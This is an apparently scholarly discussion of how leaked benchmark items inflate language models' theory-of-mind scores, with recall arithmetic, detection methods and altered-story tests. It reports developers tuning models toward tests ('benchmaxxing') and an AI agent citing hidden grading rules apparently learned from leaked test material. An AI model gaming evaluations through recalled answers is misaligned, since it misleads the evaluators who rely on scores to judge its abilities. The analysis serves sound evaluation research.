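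The gap between two respondents can also widen simply because a story counts as correct only if every question about it is answered correctly. The students averaged 85.4% on single questions and the best model 75.3%. If every story had two questions and all errors were independent, their story scores would be 0.854² and 0.753², or 72.9% and 56.7%. The gap would be 16.2 points, the same as the one Chen and colleagues found. The exact match is a coincidence, since ToMBench stories have between one and six questions, but the calculation shows that the wider gap needs no special explanation.

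A large drop may not be a sign of guessing. The three invented respondents below each answer 90% of questions correctly. Each story has six questions, with four options per question.

| Respondent | Questions right | Stories right |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random slips on one question in ten | 90% | 53% |
| Understands 87% of stories and guesses every answer on the rest | 90% | 87% |
| Always gets five kinds of question right, but knows the sixth in only a fifth of stories and guesses otherwise | 90% | 40% |

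The second respondent doesn't understand 13% of the stories, yet loses only about three points under the stricter rule because all its errors fall on the same few stories. The first understands every story but loses 37 points because its errors are spread over more of them. A tester who wants to detect guessing should therefore publish which questions a model missed in each story. If the misses are mostly on one kind of question, such as those about second-order beliefs, the model probably has a specific weakness that doesn't show up in the average.

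## How test items leak and what recall adds to a score

A model can also get an item right because the answer was in its training data. If a web page printed the salt story with option C marked as correct, the model may just be recalling that Cao Sheng is hinting that dinner is short of salt. Better distractors don't prevent this, because well-written items can leak as easily as bad ones.

### What the model may have seen

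A leaked item helps a model most when the training data also includes its answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for very large collections of web text and used it to look for questions from 24 tests. They counted an item as present if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared somewhere in a collection. Depending on the collection, 58% to 83% of the items they found came with the answer in the test's own format, and another 2% to 6% came with the answer in ordinary prose.

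For 11% to 30% of the items, the question appeared without an answer. This kind of leak can make a story familiar to a model, but it doesn't give the model the correct answer to memorize. Chen and colleagues did not give GPT-4 the correct answers when they had it translate ToMBench, so any leak from that step would have been of this milder kind.

A paraphrase or translation of a test item can reveal the answer as well as the original does. A model that learned the answer to a ToMBench item in Chinese may be able to use it on the English version. Xu and colleagues' search would miss a paraphrase because it looks for identical characters. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) suggest asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. If so, the item itself leaked, even if the wording differs.

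By that rule, the old psychological tests are a separate problem. If someone rewrote the Sally and Anne story with a coin and two drawers and never published the new version, a model could still have learned the original and its answer. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test based on published case reports. Keeping the test private doesn't help in either case, because the source material is already public.

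### Practice on the same kind of item

A model can also improve on a test by training on many items of the same pattern, without seeing the test's own items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split tests in half to tell this template familiarity apart from recall. They trained Olmo 3, a small open model, on exact copies or rewritten versions of the items in one half, then tested it on both halves.

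On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by only 2 points on the other. Most of the 17-point gain came from remembering particular items. On MuSR, which asks about stories such as murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. The model had not trained on the second half, so it can't have remembered those answers from this training.

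The model's score on another set of detective stories stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the pattern of MuSR's items without becoming much better at solving mysteries in general. The evidence is fairly weak, as they acknowledge, because 28% is close to chance and a modest improvement may not show up on a test the model can barely do. The training data also included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gain may have come from imitating its reasoning.

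In a second experiment, they mixed rewritten MuSR items into ordinary training data, with four versions of each item per 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mix were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the unseen half than the same models trained without those items. The researchers consider the rate realistic for a single item, but with 125 items, imitations of MuSR made up 5% of the training set.

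Theory-of-mind tests show a similar pattern. Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM, a bank of stories that mainly require tracking events and beliefs. Its ExploreToM score rose from 49.5% to between 93% and 96%, depending on the training method, but its score on Hi-ToM, which tests more deeply nested beliefs, fell from 38.5% to about 32%. ExploreToM is one of the banks that failed their audit for shortcuts, so the model had probably learned rules that work only on that bank.

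Developers can also tune a model towards a test on purpose without using its test items. They might write similar items, train on its answer format or guess what its grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and calls training on the test items themselves "benchleaking". Wu and colleagues openly trained their models on items similar to those they kept for testing. The test scores show how well the models handle that kind of item, but are weaker evidence of their social reasoning elsewhere.

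A child who hears many false-belief stories may come to understand false beliefs better, so practice is not a problem in itself. Angulo and colleagues treat familiarity with a pattern as a problem only when it lets a model reach the answer without the ability the test is meant to measure.

### How items get into training data

One way test items leak is through the psychology papers that print the classic stories. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* that many later studies tested models with the same prompts or slightly altered ones. Each new paper can put another copy of the story on the web, often with a discussion of the right answer.

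Newer tests often leak through their own release. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists about 40 theory-of-mind tests, more than 20 of which have public data. People then copy new tests to other repositories, forums and datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and the copies are hard to keep out of later training data. Restricting access to the original files does not fully solve this, because a model can also pick up items from merged datasets or another model's output.

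One test can leak through another. CogToM's version of the amusement park item comes with the correct answer and an explanation, so a developer who removed ToMBench from the training data but kept CogToM would still be training on a close copy of a ToMBench item. Xu and colleagues traced other leaks to online quizzes based on a test, and to papers and blogs that quote an item as an example.

Study sites are another likely route for leaks, at least for school and university subjects. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained a substantial part of the question and the exact text of the correct answer.

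Everyday social questions seem to be rarer online. Xu and colleagues searched for 1,000 Social IQa items and found none in a collection that ends in 2020, 0.5% in one that ends in 2022, and 0.2% and 4.4% in two web crawls from early 2025. The difference between crawls made so close together suggests that a few pages containing many items can greatly change the percentage found.

Researchers also train models on theory-of-mind tests deliberately. Zhong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on OpenToM, raising its score on that test from 46% to 89%, and they note that earlier projects often trained on FANToM and Hi-ToM. If researchers publish their training files, other developers may add them to larger collections of sample requests and answers without noticing which tests they contain. Sarıtaş and colleagues report that researchers mostly evaluate models trained this way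 on items very similar to the training data, so the scores can be misleading even without a leak.

### Web search during the test

A model that can search the web may find an item it never saw in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied systems that search for and read web pages before they answer. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

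- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results point to the test itself, such as a page that hosts ToMBench.
- **Question context.** The system opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer.** The page contains both the question and the answer.

The study covered only medical questions. The table shows how one system, Tongyi Deep Research, did on 2,089 questions from a medical entrance exam, grouped by the most serious leak the system came across for each one.

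| Most serious leak | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 90.2% |
| Benchmark metadata | 44.7% | 84.4% |
| Question context | 5.5% | 61.7% |
| Explicit answer | 24.3% | 94.9% |

Wang and colleagues assume that the questions in the groups they compare are about equally hard, which is doubtful. A system that can't work out an answer will probably search longer and so come across more copies of the question. That would explain why accuracy was lowest when the system found the question without the answer. It would also mean the gap between 94.9% and 90.2% understates how much the leaked answers helped.

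Turning search off removes this route, so the same test can leak in one run but not in another. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that testers should record this kind of leakage with each score, since the test's writers can't rule it out for runs by other people.

### The letter, the wording or the story

A model may memorize different parts of a leaked item. Suppose the salt item leaked with C as its key, and a tester then moves the correct option, the hint about salt, to A. A model that memorized only the letter C will now get the item wrong, while one that memorized the wording of the key will find it at A. A model that memorized the story and its answer can also find the key, and it may still answer correctly when no options are given or recognize the story in another language.

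Shuffling the options therefore prevents only recall of the correct letter. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when a website listed the options in a different order from the test. The leaked answer could mislead the system at first, but the system sometimes corrected itself after another turn or two of reasoning.

### How much recall adds

A simple model shows how much a leak can raise a score. Let A be the accuracy a model would have without recall, L the share of items that leaked, and r the chance that the model recalls the key of a leaked item. Its accuracy on the other items is A. On a leaked item, it is right if it recalls the key, and if it doesn't, it still has its usual chance A. The observed accuracy is therefore

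(1 − L) × A + L × (r + (1 − r) × A) = A + L × r × (1 − A)

The gain contains the factor 1 − A because recall helps only on items the model would otherwise get wrong.

With A = 0.70, L = 0.40 and r = 0.80, the observed accuracy is 0.796, which is higher than the 0.76 scored by a better model that has seen none of the items. The weaker model would score higher whenever L × r is more than 0.20, for example if half the items had leaked and it had an even chance of recalling each one.

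The calculation assumes that the leaked items are as difficult as the rest. If the model could solve 90% of the leaked items without recall, and its overall accuracy without recall were still 0.70, recall would raise the score only to 0.732. If it could solve just 50% of them, recall would raise the score to 0.86. The calculation also leaves out template familiarity, which raises A on leaked and unleaked items alike.

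Recall raises scores most on the tasks a model does worst on. On ToMBench, a leak would probably raise scores more on the persuasion task, which even the students found hard, than on the hinting task. Recall also raises scores on items with a wrong or disputed answer key, because a model that remembers the key to the amusement park item will choose the noise-control research whether or not that is the best way to persuade a father.

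Shuffling the answer options can make a leak's effect on the score look larger than it was. In the first example, the model recalls the key on 32% of the items. If it recalls only the letters and still answers with them after four options are shuffled, it will be right on about a quarter of those items. Its score will then fall by 24 points, from 0.796 to 0.556, although the leak had added less than 10 points.

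*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes a deliberately strict rule that gives no credit for leaked items. If a tester could identify exactly the 32% of items that the model recalls, counting them all as wrong would lower the score to 0.476, well below the 0.70 the model would get without recall. Excluding those items from the total as well would give 0.476/0.68, or 0.70, again assuming that they are no easier than the rest.

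Reddy M and Karmakar estimate the gain on MMLU by multiplying observed accuracy, the share of leaked items and a fixed factor of 0.4. With 74% accuracy and 13.8% of the items leaked, the gain is about four points. In their formula the gain grows with accuracy, although a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers for recall to correct. Under the simple model above, a four-point gain would require the language model to recall the keys of more than 95% of the leaked items. That seems too high, especially since the 13.8% are items found on the web, and some of them may not have been in the training data.

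### Small, famous and formulaic tests

A single page can reveal much of a small item bank. For a ToMBench ability with only 20 items, L would be 0.25 if a paper printed five of them with their answers.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models memorize a text more when it occurs more often in the training data, and that larger models memorize more than smaller ones. Famous test items have many copies, so the Sally and Anne story is a likely candidate for memorization, especially by larger models.

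A developer can prepare a model for a formulaic test even if none of its items leak, by producing thousands of similar stories with different names, objects and rooms. Sarıtaş and colleagues report that the psychologist Tomer Ullman warned that publishing a program that generates test items could backfire, because later models could memorize large numbers of its examples.

Recall can also add little to the score on a well-known test if the model would answer most items correctly without it. If a model would solve 98% of simple false-belief stories anyway, recall can add at most two points. In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical questions, but scored 99% with search and 97% without. Even if it had copied every answer it found, the simple model predicts an increase of only 1.8 points.

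### Exposure without recall

A model can train on an item and still fail to recall the correct answer. Singh tested this with 2,048 invented four-option items about database queries and short Python programs. The correct option was arbitrary, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. Singh split the items in half and trained a separate version of each model on each half, with the answers included, showing each item 64 times. At test time, the options appeared in every rotation, so remembering the correct option's letter couldn't help.

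Accuracy was about 25% on items a model version had not seen and between 28% and 36% on items it had seen. If the gain came only from recalled answer keys, the share of items recalled, r, was between 4% and 14%. Rewording the items hardly changed the gain, so the models had not just memorized their exact text.

These values of r are probably low for a well-known story, because Singh applied the effect of the extra training at less than half strength and an arbitrary answer is harder to learn than one that makes sense. Spiesberger and colleagues' results on programming problems correspond to a higher r, about 0.28. After training on exact copies, Olmo 3 solved 63% of the problems it had seen and 49% of the others. But an item that appears only once or twice on the web is repeated far less than the items in these experiments.

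Two older theory-of-mind tests, BigToM and OpenToM, were public before developers trained many current models. *MuSeToM* (2026) nevertheless reports no sign that the models it examined could reproduce a sample of stories from these tests. A model that can't reproduce a story might still recall the answer when given the story.

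## Detecting leaked items

Most developers do not publish the data they train their models on, so outsiders rarely know for certain which test items it contains. Testers can look for copies of the items on the web, study the probabilities a model gives to an item, or try to get the model to write out items that are not in the prompt. Which methods they can use depends on how much access the developer gives.

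### Searching the training data

A tester who has the training data can search it for the test items. A search for whole items would miss a copy with one corrected typo, so most searches use shorter pieces, such as n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The nine-word sentence "Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves" contains two 8-grams, starting at "Sally" and "puts". The tester cuts each item into n-grams, looks them up and flags the item if enough appear in the data. Xu and colleagues did this with runs of 50 characters instead of words.

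A match is the most direct evidence that an item's text was in the training data, but Singh's experiment showed that a model can train on an item and still fail to recall its answer. Stock sentences can also produce false matches. Many psychology papers contain the question "Where will Sally look for her marble?", so a search could flag a new story that ends with the same question.

The search also misses rewritten copies, because changing one word alters every n-gram that contains it. A story of 50 words has 43 8-grams, and six evenly spaced changes are enough to alter them all. Renaming the characters and replacing the marble with a coin could easily change that many words without affecting the answer.

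### Searching the web

When a model's training data isn't public, the nearest substitute is the web, where much of that data came from. BenchMarker, the toolkit that also looks for shortcuts, sends the question and the correct answer to a search engine. A language model then checks whether the results contain the item exactly or almost exactly. A page that only contains the knowledge needed to answer the question doesn't count as a match.

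Balepur and colleagues compared this method with manual searches for 229 items on four search engines. The best combination, Google with GPT-5 as the judge, agreed with the manual searches on 71% of the items. Of the items it flagged, 86% were online (its precision). But the published scores imply that it found only about 56% of the items that people had found. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to Google's search API, which returns only some of the results that a person would see.

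More than half of the 229 items were online. In a bank where few items are online, precision would probably be lower than 86%, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

Failing to find a test's items through a web search is weak evidence that they haven't leaked. HellaSwag, a test about everyday events, has been public since 2019, yet the share of its items that BenchMarker found online rounds to zero. Developers can download a whole test as a single file, and its contents may never appear in search results. Finding an item online doesn't prove that it leaked either, because the page may have appeared too late to be in the model's training data.

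Finding an item online also doesn't show that models scored higher because of it. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the items that BenchMarker found online and 75% on the others, which suggests recall. But in eight of the 12 tests in the audit, the models did slightly worse on the items found online. On Social IQa, all ten models got every online item right, compared with an average of 80% on the rest. Ten perfect scores are hard to believe on a large set, so BenchMarker probably found only a handful of items online, and the result is very weak evidence about Social IQa as a whole.

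### The option-order test

Some methods use the probability that a language model gives to a text, which is calculated from how likely each word or part of a word is after the ones before it. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, use these probabilities to test for leaks in multiple-choice banks. The order of the options in an item is usually arbitrary, so if a model gives a higher probability to the published order than to any other, it may have seen the item before.

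The salt item has four options, which can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to the question and options in each order, and flags the item if the published order is the most probable. If every order is equally likely to rank first, this happens for one item in 24 on average. A bank of 600 four-option items would therefore produce about 25 flagged items by chance, with a standard deviation of about five. One flagged item is thus weak evidence of a leak, but chance would be very unlikely to produce 60.

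Ni and colleagues tried the test on leaks they had created. They took 1,000 MMLU items, trained LLaMA-2-7B further on 500 of them and ran the test on all 1,000. The test flagged 62% of the 500 trained items after one pass of training and 97% after ten. With Qwen2-7B and CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, it flagged only 26% after one pass, so it can easily miss items that a model has seen once.

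False alarms are a bigger problem. The published precision implies that after one pass the test also flagged about 20% of the 500 MMLU items that Ni and colleagues had held back, compared with the 4% expected by chance. On CMMLU it flagged about 6%. The MMLU rate may be high because some options have a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, and a model will assign that order a higher probability even if it was never trained on the item. MMLU may also have been in LLaMA-2's original training data, in which case some of the false alarms were real leaks.

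The false-alarm rate matters a lot when a tester estimates how much of a bank has leaked. Let L be the share of items that leaked, d the share of leaked items that the test flags, and f the share of other items that it flags. The total share flagged is

s = L × d + (1 − L) × f

and therefore

L = (s − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the test flags 180 of 600 items, so s is 0.30, and suppose d is 0.62, as in the MMLU experiment. The estimated share of the bank that leaked is then 45% if f is 1/24 and 24% if f is 0.20.

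The options in tests of social cognition also have natural orders. A false-belief item may list the basket before the box because the story mentions them in that order. The option-order test is useless for yes/no items, because they have only two possible orders, which makes the chance level one half, and almost any model will assign a higher probability to "yes" followed by "no".

Comparing several models on the same bank helps distinguish leaked items from items whose options have a natural order, because all the models should tend to prefer a natural order. Ni and colleagues tested 35 models on CMB, a bank of Chinese medical questions with five options. Qwen2-72B preferred the published order on 42% of the items, compared with 1 in 120 expected by chance, and the Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of the others. Natural orders can't explain such a gap. However, the models may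 have learned the questions from an older source with the same option order rather than from CMB itself.

If a developer shuffled the options before training, training doesn't make the published order more probable than the others. Ni and colleagues have a second version of the test for this case, which checks whether any order is far more probable to the model than the rest. After one pass of training, this version was right about half the time, no better than chance. After ten passes, it was right 80% to 85% of the time, but it still flagged about a quarter of the items the model hadn't trained on.

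### Base models that keep writing

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported much more direct evidence. The study tested base models, which have gone through pre-training but not the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a few solved exam questions and one unsolved question, it will usually answer the unsolved one and then write another question in the same style. Testers normally cut the output off after the answer, but in this study the researchers let the models keep writing.

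The researchers gave each model a few solved examples (five for most multiple-choice tests) and one test question, switched off the signals that end an answer, and let it write up to a length limit. They then compared its output with every item in the same test that wasn't in the prompt. They counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, all the options and the correct answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and option order, but didn't count paraphrases.

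One of the models, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, was tested on OpenBookQA, which covers basic science and common sense. After answering a question about saving money for a holiday, it wrote out more questions in the same order as the test file, starting with one about where fog is likely and one about what predators eat. Of the next 15 questions it wrote, 14 matched the test completely. On HumanEval, a programming test, both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced the misspelling "examble".

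The table gives the percentage of each test that the four base models wrote out in this way.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
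| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

Nobody could guess 14 complete questions, with their options, in the order they appear in a file, so the evidence that OpenBookQA leaked into ERNIE's training data is about as strong as it can be without seeing that data.

WinoGrande is different because its sentences come in pairs. In one pair, the first sentence says that Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so ___ always gets the easier cases, and the answer is Maria. The second sentence replaces "easier" with "harder", which changes the answer to Sarah. A model given one sentence in the prompt can write the other even if it wasn't in the training data. The four models reproduce WinoGrande sentences at similar rates, including the two that match almost nothing on most other tests, and the researchers do not treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

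The same thing would happen with ToMBench, which has up to six questions about each story. A model that sees a story and one of its questions could work out another, so a tester would have to ignore matches that share a story with the prompt.

Low rates are harder to interpret than high ones. The researchers note that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data was clean. Their length limit for MMLU was a quarter of that for OpenBookQA, so the models had less room to reproduce MMLU items, and the two rates are not directly comparable. The strict matching rule can also hide a leak. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the rule also required the HumanEval+ solution.

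### Scoring leaked items as wrong

The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with no credit for leaked items, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

Counting every leaked item as wrong gives a conservative score rather than an estimate of ability, because a model could have solved many of those items anyway. Under this rule, ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA drops from 98.6% to 14.2%. The most it could have scored was 14.6%, because it wrote out all but 73 of the items, and it got 71 of those 73 right. DeepSeek wrote out none of the items and scored 95.8%, so the questions are easy for models of this kind.

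Excluding the leaked items gives a better idea of how much ERNIE gained from them. With them included, it scored 59% on GPQA-Main, compared with 48% to 51% for the other three models. The published figures imply that it got 76% of the leaked items right and 50% of the rest, which is about level with the other models. The 50% is only a rough estimate, because some of the remaining items may also have leaked and the leaked ones may have been easier. ERNIE also missed a quarter of the items whose answers it had written out elsewhere, so a model that can reproduce an item under one prompt doesn't always use it under another.

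The Anti-Hack score is reliable only if the matches are real leaks. WinoGrande accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek lost, even though the researchers do not regard its matches as leaks. The score also removes nothing for leaks that the method missed.

None of the 20 tests measures theory of mind. The study shows that whole test files have entered the pre-training data of some public base models, but it doesn't show whether ToMBench or CogToM was among them. The method would work on either test, but it requires the base model, which is rarely available for the latest commercial chatbots.

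The study also looked for leaks in a model after its later training. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an AI agent, worked on computer tasks with hidden grading rules. In 14% of the tasks, it mentioned a hidden rule that neither its instructions nor its tools had given it, compared with 2% for the earlier Kimi-K3. In a task about harmonizing a chorale, it listed the same four vocal ranges as the hidden test. Music textbooks also give such ranges, so any one of these cases could be an informed guess. The increase between versions is harder to explain as guessing, but the counts are small (nine tasks versus one), and a language model decided what counted as a hidden rule.

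### Finishing an item or filling a gap

With an ordinary chatbot, testers can only send prompts and read the replies. They can give the model the first part of an item, ask it to write the rest word for word, and compare the result with the original.

A match between a model's continuation and the original item is stronger evidence of a leak when the ending is hard to predict. If an item begins with Sally putting a marble in her basket and leaving the room, anyone who knows the genre can guess that Anne moves it. If the salt item is cut off after Cao Sheng takes a bite, he could say almost anything, so a model that continued with his question about the salt and then the four original options would almost certainly have seen the item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids the problem of predictable endings by leaving every part of the target item out of the prompt.

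Another approach is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to restore it. A model that supplies it word for word has probably seen it before, because the question doesn't determine what the wrong options say. For example, a question about dinner need not have a wrong option about buying more ingredients. Hiding the correct answer is a poor test because a model can work it out from the question.

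In 2026, Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models for memorization of 513 MMLU questions. In one probe, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it for the hidden one. In a separate probe, they removed the longest content word from the question and asked the model to supply it. On average, 72.5% of the questions triggered what they call memorization signals.

That figure is hard to interpret because a question counts if either probe succeeds, and both probes are easy to pass. For the hidden option, the model only had to match half of the words. Exact matches averaged 14.2%. In the repaired soup item, every option begins with "He thinks that Priya". If the tester hides "He thinks that Priya wants his advice", a guess such as "He thinks that Priya is a good cook" matches four of the seven words and passes, even though no model could have seen that item before.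 Giving options a parallel structure is good practice because it removes clues, but it also makes this kind of false alarm more likely.

Even an exact match does not always show that an item leaked. If the options are the four combinations of true and false for two statements, a model can work out the hidden option from the three visible ones.

The missing-word probe has a similar weakness. Reddy M and Karmakar compare its success rate of 47% with a chance level of about 0.002%, which assumes that the model picks at random from a whole vocabulary. But a model can often work out the word from its context. If the missing word in "Where will Sally look for the ___?" is "marble", a model that has just read the story can supply it.

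DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a technical problem. It matched at least half of the hidden option on 77% of the questions, more than any other model, but never restored an option or a word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had memorized MMLU's content but not its wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program didn't separate R1's answer from the long reasoning before it, which would contain many of the right words but never exactly match the missing text. The same problem could explain why R1 answered only 29% of the ordinary questions correctly in another part of the study, barely above chance and far below GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model.

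The study has no comparison with questions the models could not have seen. If a model restored at least half of a hidden option on 46% of MMLU questions and on 40% of newly written ones, only the six-point difference would suggest a leak. Without the rate on new questions, readers cannot tell how much of the 72.5% is due to memory.

### Checks on theory-of-mind tests

In the best-known check in this field, Chen and colleagues used a single prompt to ask two 2023 models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, for an example of the Sally-Anne test and its answer. In both responses, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally looks in the basket when she returns. Neither response matched the reference version word for word, and GPT-4's added that Sally goes for a walk.

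This shows that the models knew a famous story that any psychology student knows, and the prompt included the test's name, which contains both characters' names. The result doesn't show that the models had memorized a particular bank of test items, or that they used the story when they answered questions about other characters and objects. Chen and colleagues present it only as a simple verification that the old tests carry a risk, and it is a good enough reason to write new stories. It doesn't show whether ToMBench's own items have leaked since.

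Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically in *XToM*, a test in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese that takes its stories from three older English banks. ToMi consists of very short false-belief stories built from a template, FANToM of long conversations, and NegotiationToM of dialogues in which two people bargain over camping supplies. Before using these banks, the researchers asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to give an example from each one, 100 times in each language. They also gave the models the opening sentences of 100 stories from each bank and asked them to finish each story exactly. People then compared the replies with the banks.

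They found no matches at all for FANToM or NegotiationToM. For ToMi, the numbers of matches out of 100 were:

| Prompt and model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an example: DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 33 | 23 | 25 | 18 |
| Give an example: GPT-4o | 36 | 34 | 25 | 9 | 13 |
| Finish the story: DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the story: GPT-4o | 12 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

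These numbers don't measure how much of ToMi leaked. Chan and colleagues write that some replies matched "ToMi story patterns or even data instances", so the counts may include stories that only follow the pattern. All 100 requests for an example used the same prompt, so a model trained on a paper that quotes one ToMi story could have repeated that story 30 times. ToMi is in English, so to produce the matches in other languages, the models must have translated text from their training data or written new stories in the same style.

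Formulaic stories can produce exact matches by accident. Suppose a template has two characters, an object and two containers, chosen from six names, six objects and six containers. It can produce 30 × 6 × 30 = 5,400 different stories. If a bank contains 1,000 of them, a model that knows the template and the word lists, but has never seen any of the stories, will match one about 19 times in 100 attempts. A search for matching text can't distinguish this template familiarity from a leak. Chen and colleagues call ToMBench's false-belief stories "strictly templated", and suspected that template familiarity also helps to explain why GPT-4 did better on them than their students did.

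The zeros for FANToM and NegotiationToM are weak evidence against leakage. An average ToMi story has 51 English words, compared with 139 for a NegotiationToM dialogue and 636 for a FANToM conversation. Reproducing 636 words exactly is far harder than remembering which of two options is correct. With only 100 attempts, a model that could reproduce 3% of the stories would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing every time. Later training may also make chatbots less likely than base models to recite a text.

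Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not a primary concern for XToM, but their evidence shows only that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did not readily recite FANToM or NegotiationToM when given two particular prompts. Any recall of the answers might show up only as a drop in score when someone changes the story. Both item banks have also had more time to enter the training data of later models.

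### Agreement with wrong keys

One way to check for leaked items uses only the options a model chose. When an item's answer key is wrong, strong models usually disagree with it, so a model that keeps matching wrong keys may have learned them.

Land and Bikel noticed this pattern in Skywork-Reward V2, which agreed with wrong answer keys about twice as often as similar models on tests of which answers people prefer. It had trained on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections that overlap with the sources of those tests. Land and Bikel could not check whether the training data contained the test items, because the developer has not released the data for this version. They recommend treating such agreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a leak.

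The model could also have reached the same wrong answers because it shared a bias with whoever wrote the keys, such as a preference for longer answers. The comparison with similar models makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Skywork did not stand out on factual multiple-choice tests.

For a theory-of-mind bank, a tester would need a fair number of items whose keys people agree are wrong. With only five, a model that matches wrong keys 38% of the time, as Skywork's peers did, would match at least four about 7% of the time. Disputed keys are much less useful than plainly wrong ones. A model that chooses the noise-control research in the amusement park item may have memorized the key, but it may also have picked the research as the best way to persuade the father. Matching a key that marks the box as the place where Sally will look would be much stronger evidence of memorization, because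 a model that usually passes such tests would otherwise be unlikely to choose that answer.

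## Altered stories as a test of recall

Testers can also check for recalled answers by changing a small detail in a story so that the old answer becomes wrong, while keeping the rest of the wording as close to the original as possible. In the Sally and Anne story, Sally could watch through a window as Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box. Sally will now look in the box, so a model that still answers "the basket" may be recalling the old story.

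### The transparent bag

The best-known altered story is based on one in Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). In the original, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. Kosinski had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence about what Sam believes the bag is full of. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%, which is correct because Sam has only the label to go by.

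Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the bag to transparent plastic and added that you can see what is inside. Sam should now believe that the bag contains popcorn, whatever the label says. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

A second prompt, which said that Sam was delighted to have found the bag and asked the model to complete a sentence about what she loves eating, gave a different result. With the transparent bag, the model gave "popcorn" a 58% probability and "chocolate" 36%, so it favoured the right answer. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported a failure here too. Ullman traced it to a stray double space in the prompt, which made "chocolate" the more likely word. If an extra space can reverse the answer, one altered story is weak evidence of what a model remembers.

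Ullman made eight alterations, four to the popcorn story and four to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The table gives the probability of the old answer when the prompt asked directly what the character believes or thinks.

| Change to the story | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
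| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

### The dispute of 2023

The first version of Kosinski's paper, from February 2023, argued that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. It used 40 false-belief tasks, half about containers with misleading labels and half about objects that someone moves. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks in August 2021. The strongest version of GPT-3.5, davinci-003, solved 90% of them.

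Ullman replied the same month that a few telling failures should count more than a high average. Someone who gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorized the small ones. An average score of 99% would hide the problem.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) then tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its owner's unintended cues. No model did well on every task. One scored 96% on questions about moving triangles and circles, while GPT-4 scored 27% on a faux pas test, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Models tended to do better on older datasets. Shapira and colleagues point out that the newer datasets may be harder, or that models may have had more opportunity to train on the older ones.

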